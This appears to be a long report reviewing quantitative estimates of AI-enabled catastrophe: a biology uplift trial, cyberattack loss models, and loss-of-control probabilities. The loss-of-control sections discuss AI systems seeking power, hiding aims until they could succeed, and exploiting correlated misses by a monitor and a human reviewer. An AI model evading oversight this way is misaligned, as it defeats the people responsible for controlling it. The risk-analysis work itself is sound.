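Written tests can't show whether AI helps an inexperienced person do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026; Righetti is a senior author) reports a randomized trial, run by the nonprofit Active Site, that tested this directly. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks, from June to August 2025, to work on tasks that together model the production of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

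The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people who had language models completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who did not (6.6%). Hong and colleagues therefore found no significant uplift (an increase in people's chance of success, reach or number of attempts due to AI assistance).

The trial is a weak test because it recorded only nine successes. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they observed, the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. At the upper end, 17% of people with language models would succeed, nearly 11 percentage points more than those without them. The main result therefore can't quite exclude an effect as large as Righetti's 10-point threshold,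 although the trial's tasks were easier than the complete process that the threshold requires.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The language model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that language models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.3-fold (0.69 to 2.35).

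In Righetti's model, effects of this size would change the curve only a little. If technical success rises 1.3-fold for everyone except biology PhDs, the annual probability of an epidemic rises from 0.153% to 0.165%. A 2.35-fold increase raises it to 0.20%. In both cases, the unassisted PhDs still account for most of the risk. This calculation is rough because it holds attempt rates constant and assumes that AI does not help experts.

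### How forecasts moved

The trial's results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the results were known. The median forecast was 12% success without language models and 27% with them. Virologists were the furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and superforecasters were the closest, at 8% and 16%.

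Parry and colleagues also asked about the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. This is not quite a forecast of F(100,000), because an outbreak could qualify on economic damage alone.

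The forecasters also estimated the risk of an outbreak assuming that a repeat of the trial found 25% success with language models and 5% without. Their median was 0.7%, so a fivefold uplift for novices roughly doubled the estimated risk. In Righetti's model, multiplying technical success by five for everyone except biology PhDs, and changing nothing else, similarly raises the epidemic rate 1.9-fold. The median forecast of how the language model group would actually do in a repeat of the trial was only 7% success in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

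These forecasts may be too low, because the survey's participants badly underestimated progress on the virology test. The language models in the trial are also more than a year old. In a reanalysis of the trial, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) worked with colleagues at the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND to review the trial participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models had often given incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. This weakens the trial as evidence about current AI, but better advice doesn't guarantee that more people would succeed.

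### Lone actors and hands-on skill

Sceptics doubt that many lone attackers would want to start an epidemic. Terrorists usually have a cause, and an epidemic would also kill their own supporters. Attackers who only want to kill have easier methods. According to Righetti, biological attacks by terrorists killed nine people between 1970 and 2019.

That record is compatible with Righetti's estimate. At 0.15% a year, the chance of seeing no such epidemic in 50 years would be 93%, and even at 1% a year it would be 61%. The record of attempts is harder to reconcile with the estimate. Multiplying each group's size by its attempt rate gives about 2.6 attempts a year worldwide before any effect of AI, yet one database that Righetti consulted has only 13 cases of people pursuing biological agents of any kind from 1993 to 2024.

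Righetti answers that many attempts never become public. For one toxin, some specialists believed the true number of people in the US who intended to use it was more than 30 times the public count. The gap also matters less without AI help, because biology PhDs account for most of the risk and would make only one attempt every 22 years. It matters much more when AI help raises the other two groups' share to about 80% of the attacks. A sceptic could reasonably accept Righetti's lower curve and still think the upper one is several times too high.

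The other main doubt concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and can't easily learn from text. The trial gives this doubt some support, because participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and the people using the models lost confidence in them.

But the trial also provides evidence against a high skill barrier. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at growing cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it takes manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues' finding suggests that part of the problem was bad advice, which AI companies can improve. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, argue that the simplest routes to misuse require only basic laboratory skills, so attackers' inexperience is a poor safeguard.

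Automation could eventually reduce the need for manual skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents plan molecular biology experiments and run the equipment. People still built the laboratory, supplied it and dealt with some equipment failures. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could do anything dangerous with such a system.

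Another objection is that the trial included only novices, while biology PhDs account for three quarters of the risk without AI help in Righetti's model. If AI doubled only the PhDs' technical success, the epidemic rate would rise from 0.15% to 0.27%, more than it would with the trial's most optimistic estimate for novices. In reflections on the trial published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, Righetti calls for studies of expert teams but warns that these will be much harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure.

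## Estimating the cyber pathway

Cyberattacks happen every day, so analysts have far more data on them than on deliberate epidemics, but nearly all of it covers financial losses. Companies tell insurers, police and survey takers what an attack cost them. When a patient dies because an attack shut down a hospital's computers, the records usually list the cause as a stroke or an infection, and researchers can link the death to the attack only by comparing death rates. The curve is therefore based on real data for losses up to about $10 billion, but on almost no data for incidents that kill a thousand people or more.

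*Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate is based mainly on surveys of victims. Businesses and individuals each lose about $200 billion, and extra spending on defense adds $100 billion. The paper excludes indirect costs, including deaths, because they are too hard to measure. The 27 earlier estimates it reviews range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

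The $500 billion estimate, like Anterola and colleagues' $68 billion, is an annual total, so it does not give a point on a curve of single incidents. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, wrote that attacks involving AI already far exceed the "catastrophic" level of $20 billion a year. That could be true even if no individual incident were catastrophic. AI's effect would also be hard to detect in the annual totals, because a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year, and the $500 billion estimate could be wrong by several times that amount.

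### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

The research organization SaferAI has developed a method for building such estimates from their parts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack.
2. Break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
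3. Estimate the factors for attackers who get no real help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as scores on hacking tests.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change as the indicators rise.
6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing every factor from its range, as Righetti did for epidemics, to produce a distribution of annual harm.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios, from email fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. Their worked example is ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays. They assume that, without AI help, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year on small and medium-sized companies, that 6.4% of the attempts succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these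 figures gives losses of $102 million a year.

The inputs are rough. For example, the plausible number of groups ranges from 1 to 40. The 6.4% chance of success is the product of nine probabilities between 50% and 90%, one for each step that could fail. If AI raised each of the nine by a tenth of its value, the overall chance would be 2.4 times as high.

In this example, 128 attacks succeed each year. On a curve with dollars on the horizontal axis, they would add 128 to the annual frequency at every loss up to $0.8 million and nothing beyond. One attack per century costing $10.2 billion would produce the same average annual loss but a very different curve. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles rare, extreme losses poorly because they ask experts for ranges around an average. They suggest modeling the tail separately and note that decision-makers may prefer to know the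 probability of exceeding a given loss.

With the best AI systems of October 2025, the most likely annual loss in the ransomware scenario was $103 million, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. With AI that could solve every task in two hacking tests, it was $196 million, with a range from $30 million to $2.9 billion. The upper figures describe how large the average yearly loss from hundreds of separate attacks might be. The similarity between $102 million and $103 million doesn't show that AI made no difference, because the first figure is a simple product of central values and the second is the peak of a simulated distribution.

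AI at the 2025 level raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in email fraud by amateurs. The estimate fell for the other two, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. One reason was a judgment that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The other was an artifact of the estimators giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average of a skewed distribution.

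### Experts compared with language models

The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios while playing five different kinds of security specialist, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. For the remaining scenario, ransomware against smaller companies, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine accepted. These experts used a form of the Delphi method, in which participants make estimates, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers.

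In the scenario that both groups estimated, the language model's probabilities differed from the experts' by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. These differences compound when the estimates are multiplied together, and the experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times the model's. The tails of the experts' distributions also grew longer as the assumed AI became more capable, while the model's showed no clear pattern.

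*Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues for language-model panels partly because their estimates could be cheap enough to apply broadly. This helps when a method needs thousands of inputs, but a curve for catastrophes depends most on quantities and tails, where the model and the experts disagreed most.

Multiplying separate factors can miss how they affect one another, whoever supplies the estimates. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them, and if losses become severe, defenders will spend more to stop them. Murray and colleagues do not model how defenders would respond.

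### Worms and the $10 billion attack

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, come closer to estimating a point on the curve. A worm is malware that spreads between computers by itself, so a single release can cause enormous damage. They estimate that the two worst cases, both in 2017, cost about $1 billion (WannaCry) and $10 billion (NotPetya). These figures are uncertain. The cybercrime report they wrote with Lukosiute four months earlier cited a high-end cost of $10 billion for WannaCry.

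Both attacks could have been worse. WannaCry contained an accidental kill switch that stopped it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had tried to limit the damage to Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions could have cost about $100 billion.

They argue that most attackers cannot do this now because they lack one rare skill, developing "elite exploits", which take control of widely used software without any action by the user. Individual hackers regularly launched large worms from 1998 to 2005, but security has since improved, and states have carried out the recent major attacks.

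With the Forecasting Research Institute, Halstead and Righetti asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters what would happen if a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could develop an elite exploit in three months with the help of an AI model that anyone can download. The median probability of at least one worm costing $10 billion or more in 2026 was roughly three times as high as in a scenario where AI stopped improving. Median expected damage was two to five times as high, at tens of billions of dollars a year. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave of the survey, and they had read a draft of the report.

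If NotPetya was the only attack to cost $10 billion or more between 1998 and 2023, the historical rate is one in 26 years, or about 0.04 a year, and tripling it gives 0.12. The historical rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single event. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.001 to 0.21 a year, a much wider range than the threefold increase attributed to AI.

It is also unclear how close the assumed capability is. The median expert expected it in 2031 and the median superforecaster in 2029. Both forecasts predate Anthropic's Mythos model, and Halstead and Righetti now consider them conservative. In July 2026, Halstead and Righetti judged that the condition had not yet been met, because no version of Mythos without strong cyber safeguards was public.

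### Attacks on the power grid

A long blackout is a more direct route to mass death than a worm that destroys company data. In *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* (GovAI, July 2026), Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a cyberattack on the grid would have to cut power to about 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion of damage. That is four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The scenario amounts to 700 million person-days without power, and four orders of magnitude less is 70,000 person-days, or 280,000 people without power for six hours.

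Van der Merwe found no single skill that AI could supply to make such an attack easy. The main constraint is coordinating many different abilities against dozens or hundreds of targets. Top-tier states may already be able to do this, but the prospect of retaliation deters them outside active conflict. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier.

Past experience is also somewhat reassuring. Johansmeyer (2025), in *Lights Out*, compared several blackouts and concluded that those caused by cyberattacks had been milder and easier to repair than people feared. Johansmeyer considers it highly improbable that a cyberattack would black out tens of millions of people. As of March 2026, the US had avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, although a senior energy official warned that the threat was growing (McDonnell, 2026, *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks*).

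In a 2015 scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, a cyberattack leaves 93 million Americans without power and costs between $243 billion and $1 trillion. Lloyd's gave it a benchmark return period of 200 years, or a frequency of 0.005 a year, according to Fortune (2015). The scenario includes a rise in death rates as health and safety systems fail, but its headline result is the dollar loss.

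### From money and outages to deaths

Research on hospitals provides the most direct evidence of deaths from cyberattacks. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay estimated in 2023 that ransomware attacks on US hospitals killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021, or 7 to 11 a year across many attacks. The full toll was probably higher, because Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over. A single incident that killed 1,000 people would cause roughly 20 times as many deaths as the estimate for all six years.

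That could happen only if very many hospitals failed together. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was an accident, but it shows that shared software can cause simultaneous failures. Hospitals canceled surgeries, airlines stopped flights, and the damage exceeded $5 billion, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum*. The outage has no accepted death count.

Ordinary blackouts provide another basis. Anderson and Bell estimated in 2012 that the blackout of August 2003, which lasted about a day, caused around 90 excess deaths in New York City. The main example of a much longer outage is Hurricane Maria, which left parts of Puerto Rico without electricity for months in 2017, severely disrupted health care and did $90 billion of damage, according to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). Puerto Rico's official death toll of 2,975 includes deaths unrelated to the power supply.

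Each of these cases can be scaled up to van der Merwe's scenario of 100 million people without power for a week.

| Basis for scaling | Estimated deaths |
|---|---|
| New York's death rate for the whole 2003 blackout | 1,100 |
| Hurricane Maria's deaths per dollar of damage, at $100 billion | 3,300 |
| New York's death rate, repeated on each of seven days | 8,000 |
| Hurricane Maria's deaths per resident | 90,000 |

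The highest estimate is about 80 times the lowest. The lowest probably undercounts deaths, because backup generators run out of fuel and water systems fail as an outage continues. The highest is probably too high, because it treats a one-week outage as equivalent to months without power after a hurricane. Several thousand deaths is a reasonable middle estimate, but it assumes that the attack succeeds on a far larger scale than any so far.

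*Blackout Warfare*, a book that warns of attacks on infrastructure, contends that paralyzing the US grid and other essential systems "could kill most Americans". It bases this on a government commission's warning about electromagnetic pulses, which can damage equipment over a wide area. To kill that many people, hackers would have to cause similarly lasting damage and prevent outside help from arriving. If this claim is included, estimates range from about a thousand deaths to more than 170 million. Evidence from actual blackouts doesn't support the upper end, though it can't rule out a kind of outage that has never happened.

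### An invented curve

Since no published estimate covers deaths, the curve below is invented. It assumes that cyberattacks killing at least 1,000 people would happen 0.001 times a year with the AI systems of 2027, and that frequency falls in proportion to 1/N:

F(N) = 0.001 × (1,000 / N), for N of 1,000 or more.

| Deaths, N | F(N) per year | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻³ | 1,000 years |
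| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 years |
| 100,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 years |
| 1 million | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million years |
| 10 million | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million years |

After the tripling, attacks costing $10 billion or more happen 0.12 times a year. If frequency falls tenfold for each tenfold rise in cost, attacks costing $100 billion or more happen 0.012 times a year. The invented curve's value at 1,000 deaths, 10⁻³ a year, would then be right if one in twelve of those attacks killed at least that many people and cheaper attacks never did. Nobody has measured that fraction. F(1,000) would be 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ if the fraction were one in a hundred and 6 × 10⁻³ if it were one in two, so this single guess can change F(1,000) by a factor of 50.

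The curve can also be checked roughly against the hospital data. Extended down to one death, it implies about 6.5 deaths a year from incidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths, close to the estimate of 7 to 11 Medicare deaths a year. The check is weak because the hospital figure covers one country and one kind of attack, mostly from before criminals had useful AI. It also doesn't test the curve above 1,000 deaths.

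The slope of −1 is a convenient assumption, and no data support it. With this slope, each tenfold range of deaths adds about 2.3 expected deaths a year, however far the line continues. The real curve could have a different shape. If every attack that killed at least 1,000 people also killed at least 10,000, because only a huge blackout could do either, the curve would be flat between those points and F(10,000) would be ten times the value in the table.

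### What would move the curve

The availability of elite hacking skills would change the frequency. If the survey's tripling also applied to deadly attacks, F(1,000) without the extra AI capability would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁴. That isn't quite the value for 2021 tools, because the survey's baseline already included the AI of 2025. The risk also depends on who has access to the model. The median respondents thought that deployment safeguards, or a four-month head start for defenders, would reduce the risk compared with releasing an unrestricted model to everyone, but respondents disagreed widely about how much.

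Growing dependence on shared computer systems would increase severity. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by the International Monetary Fund that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. If deaths per attack also quadrupled, the curve would shift to the right by a factor of four. At a slope of −1, this would raise F(N) fourfold at every N, even if the number of attacks stayed the same. Offline backups and hospitals that can work on paper would shift the curve to the left.

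War could matter more than either. During the US operation to seize Venezuela's president in January 2026, a cyberattack on industrial control systems blacked out Caracas, according to Fortune (2026). If a war between major powers has a 0.5% chance of starting each year, and one in five such wars includes a grid attack that kills at least 1,000 people, these attacks would add 0.001 a year to the invented curve at 1,000 deaths, doubling it. But if those states could carry out the attack without AI, the curve for 2021 tools would rise by the same 0.001, and the marginal risk from AI would not change.

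## Estimating the chance of losing control of AI

The biological estimate starts by counting people who might attack, and the cyber estimate starts from recorded losses. Neither method works for loss of control. The AI systems themselves would do the harm, and an analyst can't count them as separate attackers, because a million copies of one model share the same flaws and might all fail together. An analyst also has no past case to scale up, because people have never permanently lost control of a powerful AI system.

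*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people give up control, from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine it to pursue their own goals. To assess the active form, researchers study what AI systems could do to escape control and how often they would try. These quantities resemble a human attacker's success rate and attempt rate. But the attempt rate is harder to observe, because a system seeking power would have reason to behave well until it expected to succeed. Published estimates therefore depend heavily on judgment and differ mainly in how they organize that judgment.

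### Chains of conditional steps

The best-known estimate multiplies six probabilities. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as hacking or scientific research, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Each premise in the table assumes that the ones above it are true. The superforecasters' answers date from May 2023 and come from Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*

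| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Some seek power and together do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
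| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| This destroys much of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's estimate is about 5%. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from 1% to 40%, and in May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

The two sets of answers give similar probabilities that the first four premises all hold, at 14% and 10%. They differ mostly on whether people could still contain AI systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith accepts that serious failures would lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents held back nuclear power. These responses could come too late if AI improved very quickly or if dangerous systems hid their aims. The final premise matters less for a curve that counts deaths, because it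 is largely an ethical question about the value of a future that AI controls.

A long chain of premises can bias the estimate downward. People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so adding premises lowers the product regardless of the actual risk. Ten premises at 80% each multiply to 11%, and twenty multiply to 1%. People also tend to forget what the earlier premises imply when they judge a later one. If AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, those efforts were probably weak, which makes the next premise more likely than it seemed at the start. Catastrophe could also happen without one of the premises being true, so Carlsmith regards the product as a lower bound.

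The superforecasters' answers are consistent with this concern. Their overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their answers to the separate premises, although these figures are medians, so the two need not match.

Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the same objections to a blogger's five-step estimate of 2.6%, and shows that multiplying a chain of probabilities can also exaggerate risk. If a forecaster gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving each of the next hundred years, the chance of doom over the century comes out at 63%.

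The disagreement remains when the argument has fewer steps. Carlsmith condensed it to three premises and again got about 5%. *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) gives the same three premises probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%.

### Fault trees and interactive models

Fault trees are a standard way for engineers to include alternative routes to a failure. A fault tree starts from the failure and works backward to its causes, joining them with AND gates, where every cause has to occur, and OR gates, where any one is enough. Analysts can use the tree to find the combinations of causes that would produce the failure and to estimate the failure's probability, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

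Carlsmith's chain is in effect a tree with a single AND gate. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* explains that Soares has argued for something closer to an OR gate, in which any of several conditions could cause catastrophe. If five independent conditions each have a 20% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.03% with an AND gate, which requires all five, and 67% with an OR gate, which requires only one.

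Fault trees can mislead when causes are not independent. Suppose an automated monitor and a human reviewer each miss 10% of an AI system's attempts to evade control. If their misses are independent, 1% of attempts get past both. If half of each one's misses come from a shared cause, such as the reviewer relying on the monitor's summaries, more than 5% get past both. A capable AI system might deliberately look for attempts that both would miss.

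*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive program based on Carlsmith's premises. Users can enter their own probabilities or use those of AI safety researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's work in 2022. The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 9.15%. A distribution fitted to their answers implies that about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and 5% would put it above 27%. The program plots this distribution as an exceedance curve, but its horizontal axis shows the estimated probability of the disaster rather than its severity.

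Users can also choose how much weight to give the chain compared with broader historical analogies. If the chain gives 9%, the analogies give 1%, and a user gives the chain three times as much weight, the weighted average is 7%.

### Comparisons with past events

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a group of past events that resemble the one they are forecasting. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several for superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across most kinds of thinking. The table shows the weighted average rate of extinction or serious failure over 50 years for five of these classes.

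| Reference class | Average rate |
|---|---|
| Species that encountered a much more intelligent one | 6.7% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 3.9% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far, extrapolated to eight billion deaths | 0.07% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction, such as asteroids | 0.005% |

Estimates of the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines the classes.

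The estimate for inventions shows how much these rates depend on the analyst's choices. No invention has caused human extinction, so it comes from a starting assumption and a count of harmless cases. Under Freitas-Groff's assumption, n harmless inventions imply a risk of 0.5 / (n + 1) for the next one. Seven inventions give a risk of about 6% and 81 give 0.6%, so an analyst who counts broad categories of invention gets a much higher risk than one who counts each invention separately.

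Critics call such arguments "reference-class tennis", because each side can pick the comparison that suits its view. Freitas-Groff answers that some comparisons are more plausible than others, and that the collection at least shows which ones a high estimate depends on, in this case mainly the effect of humans on other animals. The same exercise suggests that AGI would control 5–60% of the resources now available to humans, a far higher percentage than the chance of extinction. Much of this pathway's risk may therefore be in outcomes that a death toll would not measure.

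### Surveys and forecasting tournaments

A 2023 survey asked AI researchers to estimate the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The question had no deadline, so these estimates can't be converted to an annual rate. The organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience a similar question and got a median answer of around 50%, probably in part because worried people were more likely to attend.

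In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters spent months debating their forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The medians for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity were 12% for the experts and 2.13% for the superforecasters, according to Hadshar.

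Some of the tournament's short-term questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. For example, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. This weakens the case for preferring the superforecasters' lower risk estimates. However, accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, so the results don't show that the higher estimates are right either.

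In 2023, the institute also brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it (*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*). According to Narayanan and Kapoor, many of the two groups' disagreements came from differences in worldview that went beyond AI.

The institute surveyed another panel of experts in May and June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. If AI progress is slow until 2030, the median expert estimates a 2% chance that an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100. If progress is rapid, the median estimate is 10%.

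### Asking why catastrophe would not happen

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, describes four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity could ban such AI. If powerful AI arrives anyway, its goals could lead it to spare humanity, or people could reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Humanity is destroyed only if all four protections fail, so the chance of destruction is the product of their four chances of failure, each estimated assuming that the earlier protections have failed.

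| View | Chance that each protection works | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 66% |

The arithmetic resembles Carlsmith's, but the optimist now bears the burden of proof. Cappelen and colleagues consider the strong optimist's numbers unreasonable because each protection faces serious difficulties. For example, a ban would have to hold worldwide even though every country could gain by breaking it. Even someone who is 80% sure that barriers or a ban will prevent extremely powerful AI must be at least 75% sure of surviving it if it is built anyway, to keep the overall risk at or below 5%.

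Dependence between steps can also change the estimate substantially. Someone who thinks the strong optimist and the pessimist are equally likely to be right would give the first protection a 50% chance of failing, just like the moderate optimist. But its failure would be evidence for the pessimist, so the second protection's chance of failing would then be 82%. If that failed too, the third's would be 89%. The overall chance of destruction is 33%, about five times the moderate optimist's.

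The estimates are hard to place on an annual curve because they cover a few thousand years. They also leave out loss-of-control cases in which AI systems hold political control but people keep much of their personal freedom.

### Developers' risk reports

AI developers know more about their own systems than outside forecasters do, but their published risk reports mostly describe the risk in words. For example, Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk called the risk very low but not completely negligible. That could mean one in a thousand per model or one in a million. If five developers each released four models a year, and the risks added up, the first reading would imply a catastrophe every 50 years on average and the second one every 50,000 years. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, research on catastrophic AI risk also typically handles uncertainty through narratives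 and scenarios instead of explicit probabilities.

### Whether the probabilities are too unreliable to use

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on numbers like these. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and thousands of smaller impacts. Extinction from AI has no close precedent and no comparable theory, so estimates of it rest only on personal judgment. In the 2022 tournament, the estimates of an AI expert at the 75th percentile and a superforecaster at the 25th differed by a factor of at least 100. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs a better justification than this before it restricts people's freedom.

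Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record can show whom to trust. If one forecaster knew the true probability of every event, and another was just as good except that they never gave a probability below 1%, telling them apart would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. So forecasters could greatly overstate rare risks without anyone noticing. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that many do, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it.

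A reader's comment on the essay argues that the uncertainty also applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own position. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but it is hard to see how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They favor policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asks why policies shouldn't also have to help if it is high.

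Carlsmith also defends numbers on the grounds that vague phrases such as "significant risk" make it harder to disagree productively. The comparison with superforecasters supports this, because it showed that most of the disagreement was over the fifth premise. Narayanan and Kapoor would trust superforecasters over AI experts if they had to choose, but the tournament's follow-up found that superforecasters were worse than the experts at judging AI progress.

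The objection is a strong reason not to base a policy on a single percentage. But leaving loss of control off a frequency-severity curve amounts to giving it a frequency of zero, which is harder to defend than a rough estimate with a very wide range.

### From a long-run probability to an annual rate

If the annual rate is constant, a probability p over T years corresponds to a rate of

λ = −ln(1 − p) / T.

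A 10% chance between the end of 2026 and the end of 2100 gives 0.105 / 74 = 0.0014, or about 0.14% a year.

The rate is unlikely to be constant. AI systems that are too weak to escape control pose almost no risk of this kind. The danger might peak when capable systems first come into wide use, then fall as people learn to control them. If the whole 10% applied to the 15 years from 2031 to 2045, the rate would be 0.7% a year then and zero in 2027. Much of the 10% reflects uncertainty about whether advanced AI is hard to control, so each safe year with very capable systems should lower the estimate for later years.

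The 2026 expert panel gave forecasts for 2030, 2050 and 2100, which allow a separate rate for each period. The rates below are for an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

| Period | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 to 2030 | 0.02% a year | 0.22% a year |
| 2031 to 2050 | 0.05% a year | 0.21% a year |
| 2051 to 2100 | 0.02% a year | 0.11% a year |

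The same panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, or about 4% a year. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 800 million deaths reduces the annual frequency up to 2050 only about 20-fold if AI progress is rapid and 100-fold if it is slow. The slope is between −0.2 and −0.3, much flatter than the −1 of the invented cyber curve, although some of the smaller events would meet the damage threshold without causing 50 deaths.

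These forecasts cover every kind of AI catastrophe, but biological attacks by lone actors seem to account for little of the total risk. The fitted curve for biological attacks with AI help gives only a 0.0005% chance per year of an epidemic that kills at least 100 million people. Either the panel expects most of the risk to come from other sources, such as loss of control or war, or the biological curve falls much too steeply at the highest death tolls.

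For a 2027 curve, 0.14% a year is a usable example value for loss of control because it lies between the panel's near-term rates for slow and rapid progress. Other estimates, spread evenly over the years they cover, range from about 0.0006% a year (Freitas-Groff's lowest average estimate of extinction risk) to about 3% a year (Soares's 77% by 2070). With the AI tools of 2021, the value is effectively zero.

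## Placing extinction and permanent loss of control on the graph

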